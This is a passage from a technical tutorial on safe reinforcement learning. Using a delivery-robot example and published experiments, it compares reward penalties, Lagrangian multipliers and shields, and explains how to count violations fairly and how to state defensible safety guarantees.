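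The highest possible rate of change, here 0.002 per centimetre, is called a Lipschitz constant. Assuming this limit rules out a garden that is firm at 50 cm and treacherous at 30 cm. If there is a hidden kerb at 35 cm, the assumption is false and the calculation gives no protection. Two nearby measurements that differ by too much would show that a proposed constant is too low, but measurements cannot confirm a constant, because a sharper change may lie beyond the explored area. Support for it has to come from physics or from inspecting the site.

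### An early experiment with zero violations

Luo and Ma (2022) use neural networks for this extrapolation in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. Their method, CRABS, starts with a list of unsafe states and a safe policy that earns almost no reward. It has no prior formula for how the environment behaves, but it assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, so it does not cover random slips like those on route C.

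A barrier certificate is a function $h$ that marks out a region the agent will not leave. It has to meet these conditions:

- $h(s) \ge 0$ at the starting state,
- $h(s) < 0$ at every unsafe state,
- from any state with $h(s) \ge 0$, the policy leads only to states with $h(s') \ge 0$.

If all three conditions hold, the agent starts inside the region and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The last condition must hold for every next state that is possible under the learned model, so a more uncertain model gives a smaller region.

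CRABS repeatedly collects data inside the region, improves the model, looks for states that break the last condition, adjusts $h$ to remove them, and improves the policy within the new region. To explore, the agent samples 100 slightly random actions and takes one that the model predicts will keep it inside the region. If there is none, it follows the certified policy. As the model improves, the region grows, and the agent can reach more rewarding states.

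Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a swinging pole, two of which also had a moving cart. The states had two to four dimensions. In three of the tasks, the most rewarding behaviour was close to the safety limit, for example swinging the pole as far as possible without letting it fall below the horizontal. CRABS had no violations in four training runs per task. The other methods, including CPO and SAC, an ordinary algorithm given a penalty of 30 per violation, reached a decent reward only after hundreds of violations. SAC eventually earned more reward than CRABS in the two tasks with a cart.

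The result is impressive, but the total of zero excludes any violations that occurred while the researchers were obtaining the safe policy. They ran SAC for 100,000 steps, checked its policy every 10,000 steps and took the first safe one. The paper gives no violation count for this preparatory run, but a designer who did the same on a real pole would have to include any violations from it. The totals for two of the competing methods also exclude violations in the data they received. Four runs of a task without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of runs would contain one.

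CRABS replaces violations with the assumption that its model is calibrated, meaning that the true next state always lies within the range the model predicts. It approximates this range with the predictions of five neural networks. A designer can check calibration inside the certified region by comparing predictions with new observations. But the method depends on predictions just outside the data, where all five networks may make the same error because they share training data. Luo and Ma call calibration under such conditions an open problem and do not claim a formal guarantee.

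### When control returns to the safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a safe starting policy, smoothness and a calibrated model in a method called SOOPER. The starting policy may come from recorded data or from an imperfect simulator. At each step, the learning policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

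Here $C_t$ is the discounted cost of the episode so far. The second term is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit $d$, the agent takes the safe policy's action instead of the proposed one.

For example, suppose $d = 0.15$ and the robot estimates the slip rate on the edge at 0.1. If it adds a margin of 0.1 for uncertainty, the total is 0.2, which is above $d$, so the robot takes the street. After more data from similar paths, the margin may fall to 0.03. The total is then 0.13, and the robot can take the edge.

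To decide where to explore, the agent practises in its learned model, with extra reward for visiting uncertain states. A practice run ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over, and the agent receives as its final reward a cautious estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This encourages the agent to look for behaviour that earns more without triggering the takeover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. Like the theorem on OptPess-LP, this guarantee allows some violations whenever $d$ is positive. The rule also seems to have a gap when outcomes are random, because it adds up the costs that occurred rather than the risks the agent took. At the four gardens described earlier, a robot that gets past one edge without slipping still has a $C_t$ of zero, so it can take the next edge.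 Its expected cost over the delivery is 0.34 before discounting, more than twice the limit of 0.15. A designer whose environment has rare, random accidents should therefore calculate the total risk separately, or use the violation budget, which counts each risk before the agent takes it.

The theorem also requires known Lipschitz constants, a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics and normally distributed noise. The penalty it prescribes for uncertainty can be very large. With four state dimensions, $\gamma = 0.99$, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 and a typical confidence factor of 2, the penalty is about 5,900 times the model's uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the predicted cost of a single step, so the safe policy would remain in control for a long time.

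The designer needs to check separately that the starting policy respects the limit in every environment compatible with the prior knowledge, such as every environment that differs from the simulator by no more than a stated amount. The designer can measure this difference while the safe policy runs, but only in the places that policy visits. A policy that follows the street well may still fail if it takes over at the edge of the bed, so supervised tests should include takeovers from unfamiliar positions.

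ActSafe, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also guarantees safety during learning. As Wendl and colleagues describe it, ActSafe explores without regard to reward and guarantees a good policy only at the end, so it may collect little reward while it learns. SOOPER's guarantee also limits the reward lost during learning. Another method, MASE, assumes an emergency stop that works in every state. The designer can often judge from the machine alone whether this assumption holds, since a delivery robot can usually stop where it is but a drone in the air cannot.

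The evidence on larger tasks is more encouraging than these theoretical constants suggest. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real machine and on two sets of simulated control tasks, including OpenAI's Safety Gym. They report that in the simulated tasks it achieved substantially better reward and safety than other safe exploration methods, whether its starting policy came from recorded data or a simulator. These tests used a cost limit, so they do not extend the zero-violation result of CRABS to larger problems. Luo and Ma explain that this is hard because a model with more state dimensions needs far more data before it can predict long sequences of steps, and the agent has to collect these data without a violation while the model is still poor.

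## Measuring the three encodings in one experiment

The experiments described so far used different tasks, units and training times, so their violation counts do not show which encoding is safest. To find out, a designer has to train agents with each encoding on the same task. Even then, the result depends on what the designer counts, how carefully they tune each method and what happens after a violation.

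### What to count

All agents should take the same number of environment steps, since an agent that acts for longer has more opportunities both to break the norm and to learn. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues divided the total cost by the number of steps to get the cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}.$$

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a training run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. That still permits 250,000 unsafe steps over ten million steps. The paper counts all costs, not only those above the limit, because equal sums of costs usually mean equal risk. It also acknowledges that a long run can average away a bad start, and that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. Comparing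 runs of equal length avoids the first problem, and plotting the cost of each episode makes the swings visible.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports separate cost rates for training and for the finished policy. These rates can differ greatly. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training for four constrained methods. One task required a simulated humanoid to run under a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit by the end of training, but three had exceeded it along the way, one by an average of more than the limit itself.

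These figures come from the evaluated cost of the policy at different points in training. Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything the agent does during training, because separate test episodes can miss violations caused by exploration. When the delivery robot has settled on the street (route A) but explores in 10% of episodes, it commits 37 violations per 1,000 episodes, and a test without exploration would show none of them.

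*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead reports the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the average excess in those episodes. These two figures separate frequent small breaches from rare large ones, but they can mislead if the limit applies to an average. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the street and the edge of the bed (route C) meets an average limit of 0.05, but 5% of its episodes contain a slip, and each of those exceeds the limit by 0.95.

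The designer should report task performance alongside the violations. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) plots the highest reward reached so far against the cumulative cost. Such a plot shows how many violations each method incurred before reaching a given level of performance.

All agents also need the same norm detector, and the final count of violations should come from a separate one. Suppose the robot's sensor does not cover one corner of the bed. A shield that relies on this sensor will let the robot into that corner, and a count from the same sensor will stay at zero.

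### Tuning, seeds and preparatory runs

One method can look better than another because researchers tuned it more carefully. Most of the methods Tomilin and colleagues compared build on PPO, a common algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. When they reduced the setting that limits the size of these steps from 0.3 to 0.1 on a block-pushing task, the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of the previous leader. This setting is unrelated to safety, so a fair comparison requires tuning each method's general settings as well as its penalty or cost limit.

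Results also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer. The interval averaged ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

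For every method, the total should also include violations from preparatory runs, such as pretraining, sampling for a safety model, and training with settings the designer later rejected.

### When a violation ends the episode

Many experiments end the episode as soon as the agent breaks the norm, which can make an agent that does nothing look safe. Suppose every route takes the delivery robot 50 steps, episodes last at most 800 steps, and training lasts 100,000 steps. Two robots each choose a random route in 10% of episodes. Otherwise, one takes the street, as it has learned to do, and the other stands still until time runs out.

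| Behaviour outside exploration | Episodes in 100,000 steps | Violations | Deliveries outside exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the street | 2,000 | 73 | 1,800 |
| Stands still | 138 | 5 | 0 |

The second robot has far fewer violations only because it starts far fewer episodes. The cost rate has the same problem, because standing still adds steps without adding costs. Both robots have the same rate of violations per episode, 3.7%, and the first has fewer violations per delivery.

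Ending the episode also acts as a hidden penalty if the robot loses its delivery reward when it lands in the bed. The route across the bed (route B) is then worth nothing, and route C is worth $0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$. A penalty above 1.7 is enough to make the street the best route, compared with 3 when the robot can continue. Even an agent trained without any penalty would avoid route B, so the experiment underestimates the violations of a robot that can cross the bed and still deliver the parcel.

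Every episode in Safety Gym lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the agent does. This removes both distortions, but an agent can still avoid costs by doing very little. In the tasks with a four-legged robot, an agent with a multiplier almost met the cost limit but had an average return of zero. When two agents both respect the limit, Ray and colleagues therefore prefer one only if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure.

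### The LogiCity experiment

Ascari and colleagues compared versions of all three encodings in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to drive from a fixed starting cell to a fixed goal without hitting pedestrians. In half of the episodes, chosen at random, it was school time and pedestrians blocked the shortest path. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, committed a violation or ran out of time.

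| | Large map | Stochastic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 × 43 cells | 23 × 23 cells |
| Pedestrians at school time | 8 | 3 |
| Other danger | A military zone that is always forbidden | A 30% chance at each step of repeating the previous move |
| Time limit | 800 steps | 250 steps |

Every agent learned with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten seeds. The agents with a penalty, a multiplier or the new option-level shield chose among four options, which are behaviours that last several steps. Each option drove the agent to the next intersection in one direction. An agent with an earlier one-step shield chose single moves.

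The one-step shield uses a small logic program that reads sensors for the four neighbouring cells and calculates the probability that each move is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each move by this number, then rescales the results to add up to one. This rules out moves that are certain to break the norm but only makes risky moves less likely.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses each route with equal probability. Routes A, B and C are safe with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.9, so this shield changes the robot's choices to 53% for A, 0% for B and 47% for C. The violation rate falls from 37% to 4.7%. But if the robot has learned to take C in 99% of episodes and A in the rest, the shield reduces the share of C only to 98.9%. Unlike a shield with a threshold, this shield does not limit the risk the robot takes.

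A one-step shield also cannot tell that a safe move leads into danger later. The option-level shield therefore estimates the probability that a whole option $o$, started in state $s$, finishes safely:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the option takes. An option that took the edge at all four gardens would have a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The shield then adjusts the probabilities of the options in the same way as the one-step shield adjusts those of the moves.

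Calculating this product in advance would require a model of the environment, so a neural network, the safety critic, learns it from experience. After each step of an option, the critic's estimate for the current state moves towards

$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\big].$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that the option ends in the next state, and $\hat P$ is the critic's current estimate. In the alley described earlier, the logic program gives the third step a probability of zero, and the low estimate then spreads back to the entrance, as it does under a reward penalty. The critic speeds this up by storing and reusing past steps.

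Ascari and colleagues tested a pretrained critic and one that learned online alongside the policy. The table shows how much the option-level shield reduced cumulative violations compared with the other agents.

| Compared with | Large map, online | Stochastic map, online | Stochastic map, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no safety method | 87% | not stated | not stated |
| Options, multiplier | 83% | 80% | 99% |
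| Options, penalty | did not learn the task | 79% | 99% |
| Single moves, one-step shield | did not learn the task | 75% | 98% |

On the large map, the pretrained version had almost no violations. Both versions learned to reach the goal on both maps. Judging by the 87% and 83% figures, the multiplier prevented only about a quarter of the violations that an agent with no safety method committed on the large map.

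### The penalty and multiplier sweeps

Before the main comparison, Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties with five seeds each. The returns are discounted, so reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return.

| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Stochastic map: return | Stochastic map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
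| 0.5 | 0.00 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the large map, every penalty led to a return of zero, probably because the goal is far away and the agent met many penalties before it ever received a reward. It could then do best by avoiding danger, however small the penalty was. It could drive back and forth between safe intersections until time ran out, or stay where it was by choosing a direction with no further intersection, because such an option ends immediately. This would also explain why a penalty ten times as large made no difference to the violations.

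The agent with options and no penalty solved the large map, so a penalty between 0 and 0.1 might also have worked. The sweep did not cover this range.

The researchers tested the multiplier with 16 combinations of cost limit and step size, using three seeds for each. The large-map results below show the return before the slash and the violations after it.

| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
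|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 / 817 | 0.41 / 638 | 0.20 / 370 | 0.00 / 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 / 828 | 0.60 / 773 | 0.09 / 339 | 0.00 / 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 / 864 | 0.41 / 593 | 0.10 / 329 | 0.00 / 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 / 835 | 0.61 / 832 | 0.40 / 481 | 0.16 / 350 |

The step size mattered more than the cost limit. A larger step size reduced violations, as expected from the λ formula, but often prevented the agent from learning the task. The averages also hide differences between runs. We would expect a return of 0.41 with the reported standard error of 0.165 if two runs succeeded and the third earned nothing. In that case, the 638 violations are an average over successful and failed runs.

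Ascari and colleagues chose a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. The chosen multiplier led to 773 violations and the chosen penalty to 139, but the agents probably made very different numbers of attempts. A return of 0.60 corresponds to trips of about 100 steps, whereas an agent that runs out of time uses 800.

We can estimate the effect by assuming that an episode with a violation lasts 50 steps. If the penalised agent ran out of time in all its other episodes, it had about 760 episodes, and 18% of them ended in a violation. If the agent with the multiplier reached the goal in all its other episodes, it had about 5,300, and 15% ended in a violation. The second share was probably somewhat higher, because that agent must have failed more often at first. Most of the difference in total violations therefore seems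 to come from the number of episodes.

By the same reasoning, the online shield's result is better than its violation total alone would imply. An 83% reduction from 773 would leave about 130 violations, close to the penalised agent's total, but the shielded agent reached the goal.

### How fair the comparison was

On the stochastic map, the chosen multiplier setting had 77 violations in the sweep, and the chosen penalty had 94. The multiplier's advantage disappeared in the main comparison with ten seeds. There, the online shield had 80% fewer violations than the multiplier and 79% fewer than the penalty, so the multiplier agent must have had at least as many violations as the penalised one.

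Chance probably explains the change. The average over all 16 multiplier settings was 88 violations, and the lowest of 16 noisy results tends to be lower than its true value. With only three seeds, a 95% interval around the result of 77 violations runs from about 64 to 90. A designer should rerun the chosen setting with new seeds, as Ascari and colleagues did, and use only the new runs to estimate its violations.

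On a real car, the sweep itself would have caused many violations. Even with one run per setting, the 16 multiplier settings would have caused about 8,700 on the large map, eleven times as many as the chosen setting alone. The researchers also used different critic settings for the two maps, but they list sweeps only for the penalty and the multiplier, so a designer cannot compare how much tuning each method received.

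The near-zero result for the pretrained shield has a similar gap, because the paper gives no count of violations during pretraining. These violations may be avoidable on the large map. The logic program identifies an unsafe move before the agent makes it, and the critic can learn from that prediction alone, so a supervisor could stop the agent one step before each violation. On the stochastic map, however, the agent might repeat its previous move and hit a pedestrian anyway. Until someone counts these violations, the online version gives a safer estimate for a designer who has to train on real equipment.

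The shield also had information that the other agents lacked. All the agents observed their position and whether it was school time, but only the shields used sensors for the neighbouring cells. The researchers assumed that these sensors were noise-free and that the safety rules were correct. Any shield needs some such information, but the experiment shows only what a shield can achieve with perfect information, not how many violations would remain if a sensor sometimes missed a pedestrian.

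On the stochastic map, the chance of being carried into a pedestrian depends on the agent's previous move, which is not an input to the critic. The critic can learn only the average chance over the previous moves in its data, so its estimates may become less accurate when the policy changes.

Finally, the researchers designed the options by hand. On the large map, neither agent that used single moves learned the task, with or without a one-step shield, so the shield cannot be the only reason for the failure. Ascari and colleagues accept that the two types of shield are not comparable on this map. On the stochastic map, where both learned the task, the 75% reduction combines the effects of the options and the option-level shield. Testing an agent that used options with a one-step shield inside them would have separated the two effects.

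### Scenario-based rules for a robot

An earlier study compared penalties and multipliers on a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot3. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, trained it in simulation to reach a target without a map, using laser distance sensors. At each step the robot could move forward or turn 30 degrees to the left or right. Three rules ruled out wasteful behaviour:

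- after a turn in one direction, do not turn in the other before moving forward,
- do not turn more than 180 degrees in the same direction,
- do not turn if the target is straight ahead and the way is clear.

In scenario-based programming, an engineer writes each rule as a small separate program that watches events and blocks some of them. The program for the first rule waits for a left turn and then blocks right turns until the robot moves forward. During training, the robot could still take a blocked action, but doing so added 1 to that rule's cost. Each rule had its own cost limit and multiplier.

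An ordinary PPO agent broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode and reached the target in about 87% of episodes. With the multipliers, the violations almost disappeared and the success rate rose to about 95%. Unlike the flower bed rule, these norms helped with the task, so obeying them did not reduce the reward. The researchers used more than 100 seeds per method and confirmed on a real robot that the policies behaved much as they did in simulation.

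Networks with a violation rate near zero could still break a rule in unusual situations. Corsi and colleagues used a program that searches all possible inputs of a neural network for one that makes the network break a rule. They ran it on 60 networks from each method, all with a success rate of at least 85%. For the first rule, it found such an input in all 60 ordinary networks and in 22 of those trained with multipliers. It proved that the other 38 always obeyed the rule.

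The training method is less suitable for norms that matter from the first episode, because the multipliers stayed at zero until the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes. If reaching that threshold took 1,000 episodes at the ordinary agent's violation rates, the robot would break the rules about 33,000 times before training began to discourage violations. That many violations would be acceptable if they were unnecessary turns in a simulator, but not if a real robot were working near a flower bed.

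The method also caps the sum of the multipliers at one half and gives the reward a weight of at least one half, so the effective penalty for a violation is at most 1. The delivery robot prefers the street only when the penalty is above 3. It would therefore stay on route C however long it trained, unless the designer rescaled the reward or the cost.

Corsi and colleagues also compared their method with fixed penalties, but they used a penalty of 1.0 to compare success rates and one of 0.05 to compare violations. A large penalty is more likely to hurt the success rate and a small one to leave violations, so a fair test of the penalty method would need both results for the same penalty, preferably over a range of values. The standard multiplier method reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate.

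The study did not include a shield, although the same programs could serve as one. They identify a blocked action before the robot takes it, so the robot could obey all three rules from the first episode. But after a long series of left turns, the first two rules would block turns in both directions and leave only the move forward, even if there was a wall ahead. A designer who used these rules as a shield would have to give collision avoidance priority over them and accept a few unnecessary turns.

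## Stating a guarantee that the encoding can support

Violation counts like those from LogiCity describe completed training runs. Before a delivery robot starts learning on a real street, its owner may have to make the residents a promise about future runs. "The robot will respect the flower beds" is too vague a promise, because nobody could tell afterwards whether the owner had kept it.

### The four parts of a guarantee

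A guarantee has to specify what it limits, how strict the limit is, when in training it starts to apply, and which assumptions it depends on. For example, the owner could promise that each delivery, from the first onwards, has at most a 1% chance of a violation, provided the shield's model is correct.

The limit can apply to a step, an episode or the whole run. A low limit per step can still allow a high risk per episode, as in the four gardens example. Some guarantees hold only for a limited time. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) tightens its constraints so that the agent stays safe with the required probability up to a chosen time, and the guarantee should state that time.

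A guarantee can hold always, with a stated probability, on average, or in the limit. A guarantee in the limit is the weakest, because the violation rate can eventually approach 1% even after any number of violations in the first million episodes.

When a guarantee takes effect matters just as much. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses "safe exploration" only for learning in which every intermediate policy is safe, not just the final one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise studies constraints that must hold with certainty during training. A guarantee can also change during training. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies may exceed the safety limit by a bounded amount during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability no later policy exceeds it.

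Most methods for the standard constrained problem offer much less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists 18 methods that learn online under a limit on expected cumulative cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has a guarantee during training as well. The survey also lists ten methods for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step, and nine of these have a guarantee during training. As the two gardens showed, such a guarantee has to rest on prior knowledge, so the designer should check the assumptions first.

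### Which constraints imply others

Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint. Three limit an expected cost, either over an episode, for visits to unsafe states, or at each step. A fourth limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. The remaining three must hold with certainty. One of these limits an episode's total cost, and the other two limit the cost at every step, one with a fixed threshold and one with a threshold that changes over time.

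Designers will probably most often need the result derived earlier from Markov's inequality, that an average of at most 0.01 violations per episode implies that at most 1% of episodes contain one. The converse is false. A robot that slips in one episode out of 200 and then needs ten steps to leave the bed breaks the norm in 0.5% of episodes but averages 0.05 violations per episode. This robot would fail a limit of 0.01 on the average, although it meets a 1% limit on the chance of any violation. Wachi and colleagues call the stricter limit a conservative approximation.

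The approximation is useful because most ready-made software for safe learning limits cumulative costs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that learning tended to stall when the constraint was on the chance of any violation, possibly because that signal is sparse. Its experiments limited an expected cost instead.

Discounting weakens the implication because later violations count for less. The same paper calculates the effect when a designer divides a permitted risk of 1% equally among the steps of an episode and discounts both the violations and the allowance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, the chance of a violation can be as high as 1.7%. With 1,000 steps, the bound is above 100% and therefore useless. A designer can avoid the problem by setting $\gamma = 1$ for costs or by reducing the allowance to compensate.

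A limit on an episode's total cost can be rewritten as a limit on each step. If the robot may spend at most three steps per episode on the bed, a counter starts at three and drops by one with each step there. The total stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the counter's current value. This is why Wachi and colleagues treat a limit that must hold with certainty at every step, with a changing threshold, as the most general of the three strict forms.

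A limit that holds with certainty in every episode also holds on average, but a limit that holds on average may be exceeded in some episodes. This difference disappears when the limit is zero, because costs cannot be negative and so can average zero only if violations have zero probability. For "never enter the flower bed", all these forms require the same behaviour, and the designer can concentrate on finding a method whose assumptions hold.

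### Five promises and their overstatements

The table gives, for each of five set-ups, a promise the owner could defend. Violations are counted per episode, and the limit is 1% for every method that has one.

| Set-up | Defensible promise | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | With a penalty of 4 and a sensor that registers every violation, the best policy for the penalised reward stays off the bed. | The penalty keeps the robot off the bed. |
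| Multiplier method | If λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, has no cap, responds to every violation and ends no higher than 3, the robot commits at most 130 violations in 10,000 episodes. | The risk is at most 1% in every episode. |
| Constrained method with a safe starting policy | With at least 95% probability, every policy used in training has a violation rate of at most 1%, if the starting policy's rate is below 1% and the method's other assumptions hold. | The robot learns without violations. |
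| Shield with a known model | From the first episode, each episode has at most a 1% chance of a violation, if the model is correct and a shield with a violation budget of 0.01 is running. | The shield makes violations impossible. |
| Shield with an estimated model | Our sampling procedure had at least a 95% chance of producing a model with which the shield keeps the risk at or below 1% per episode, if the samples came from the robot's real environment. | The robot is 95% safe. |

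The guarantee for a reward penalty applies to a policy that the robot may never reach, and it does not limit violations during learning. A penalty can still work well in practice. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated humanoid robot had to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. An agent trained with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and successful as one trained with the paper's constrained method. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In a drone task, larger penalties made training unstable.

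With a multiplier, the 130 violations are the 100 that the limit allows plus the 30 that raise λ to 3. The owner can check the final value of λ only after the run, so the promise is conditional until then. The promise also does not limit the risk in any single episode, since the robot may cross the bed in its first few deliveries.

For a safe starting policy, the phrase "zero constraint violation" is the usual source of overstatement, because it still permits norm violations up to the limit. The other assumptions also need checking. The theorem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the policy to exceed the limit by a margin for estimation errors, unless the designer tightens the limit by the same margin. It also requires many trial episodes before each update, about four billion for a network with 10,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an error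 of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.00005 per update. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement, and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. A designer who also uses fewer episodes than required can cite the experiments but not the theorem.

A shield can prevent only what its model and sensors identify as a violation. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. There may also be no policy that meets the required limit. If the safest way to make a delivery has a 3% risk, no shield can guarantee a risk of 1%. Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. The owner then has to change the risk limit stated in the guarantee too.

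### Repetition and confidence

A limit of 1% per episode sounds strict, but it permits

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$$

expected violations in 10,000 episodes. If the robot is exactly at the limit and the episodes are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120. The chance of completing even 100 episodes without a violation is only 37%. An owner who wants at most one expected violation in 10,000 episodes needs a limit of 0.01%. For a 95% chance of none at all, the limit has to be about 0.0005%. The same calculation applies to a fleet, since 50 robots with 200 deliveries each also make 10,000 deliveries.

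The 95% confidence applies to the estimated model, not to each episode. Suppose 20 owners each collect their own data and build a shield with 95% confidence and a limit of 1% per episode. On average, at most one of them will have a model that misses the true probabilities. The other 19 can each expect at most 100 violations in 10,000 episodes. The owner with the faulty model has no guarantee, and in the worst case their robot breaks the norm in all 10,000.

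If each episode instead had a separate 5% risk, each of the 20 owners would see about 500 violations. The average per owner is similar in the two cases, at most 595 in the first and 500 in the second, but the first concentrates the danger in a single run. A faulty model can make the guarantee fail for a whole run at once, although it may cause no violations if the error is small or concerns a place that the robot never visits. Installing the same model on 20 robots makes this worse, because all of them would share the error.

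Confidence also shrinks when the method makes new estimates during training. The guarantee in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers all $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate in one update. With $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is 90% for 100 updates and zero for 1,000. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a guarantee of the same form.

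A designer who knows the number of updates can divide the permitted error among them. If training has no fixed end, update $k$ can receive an error of

$$\delta_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

These errors never add up to more than 0.05, however long training lasts, but later updates need more data. The paper's formula for the constraint estimate implies that the thousandth update would need about 3.6 times as many trial episodes as the first.

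### What a clean record proves

The calculation behind the 59-trip test also gives an upper bound on the violation rate. After $n$ independent episodes with a fixed policy and no violations, the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
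| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

At this bound, the next $n$ episodes would contain about three violations on average, so a year without violations does not rule out a few in the following year, even if nothing changes.

The assumption of a fixed policy does not hold during learning. Suppose the robot makes 300 clean deliveries, 290 along the street (route A) and ten along the edge of the bed (route C). This is plausible, because ten trips along the edge have a 35% chance of passing without a slip. If the robot then switches to the edge for good, its violation rate is 10%, not the 1% in the table. A clean record during learning can give an upper bound on the average violation rate of the policies used so far, but not on the rate of the latest one.

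Deciding when to stop testing based on the results has a similar effect. A robot that always takes the edge will eventually make 59 clean trips in a row, after about 5,000 trips on average. If the owner waits for such a streak, it doesn't show that the route is safe. For a valid result, the owner should freeze the policy and fix the number of test episodes before starting to count. The episodes must also represent the conditions of later use, so 300 deliveries on dry summer days do not establish the slip rate in winter.

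### Choosing an encoding

The designer can work through these steps in order:

1. Decide whether people can repair the damage from a violation. If a single one is unacceptable, neither a penalty nor a multiplier can be the main safeguard, because both need violations to learn from.
2. Look for a safety model. A complete list of each action's possible outcomes is enough for an absolute shield. With known probabilities, the designer can use a violation budget, and with samples, a robust shield.
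3. If there is no model, look for a safe starting policy and measure its violation rate. If that rate is below a positive limit, a constrained method can use the difference to explore. If the limit is zero, the robot should keep to this policy until the designer knows more about the alternatives.
4. Check whether a simulator or recorded data can replace early learning in the real environment. Wachi and colleagues consider learning from recorded data promising where there is enough of it or a faithful simulator, because training then poses no risk. The finished policy still needs its own test.
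5. If none of these is available and violations are irreversible, do not let the agent learn on the real equipment. If the damage is repairable, use a penalty when the price of a violation is known, and a multiplier when the tolerated number is known.

Many designers will know some dangers but not others. The delivery robot's map shows that route B crosses the bed, but not how often the robot slips on route C. A shield can block B from the start, while a penalty or constraint addresses the slips on C. Once the robot has settled on the street but still explores in 10% of episodes, this combination reduces violations from 37 to five per 1,000 episodes. The number falls because a random choice can now lead only to the street or route C.

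The shield does not reduce the initial excess of violations under a multiplier, because λ still has to rise to 3 whether the violations happen on B or C. A designer who adds a shield to a multiplier should therefore also start λ at a higher value.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest another combination, in which the shield also lowers the reward for risky actions. If the robot tries to cross the bed, the shield can block the move and the system can subtract a penalty for the attempt. The robot then learns to avoid B without ever entering the bed, and it may behave better if the shield later fails.

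### What to log and when to stop

For each violation, the log should record the step and episode, the version of the policy, the value of λ if there is one, and whether the action was exploratory. With a shield, the log should also record blocked actions, uses of the fallback and the predicted risk of each executed action. Frequent fallbacks indicate that the robot often reaches states where the threshold no longer applies. Records of sensor faults and of changes in the weather or the street help the designer check whether the assumptions still hold.

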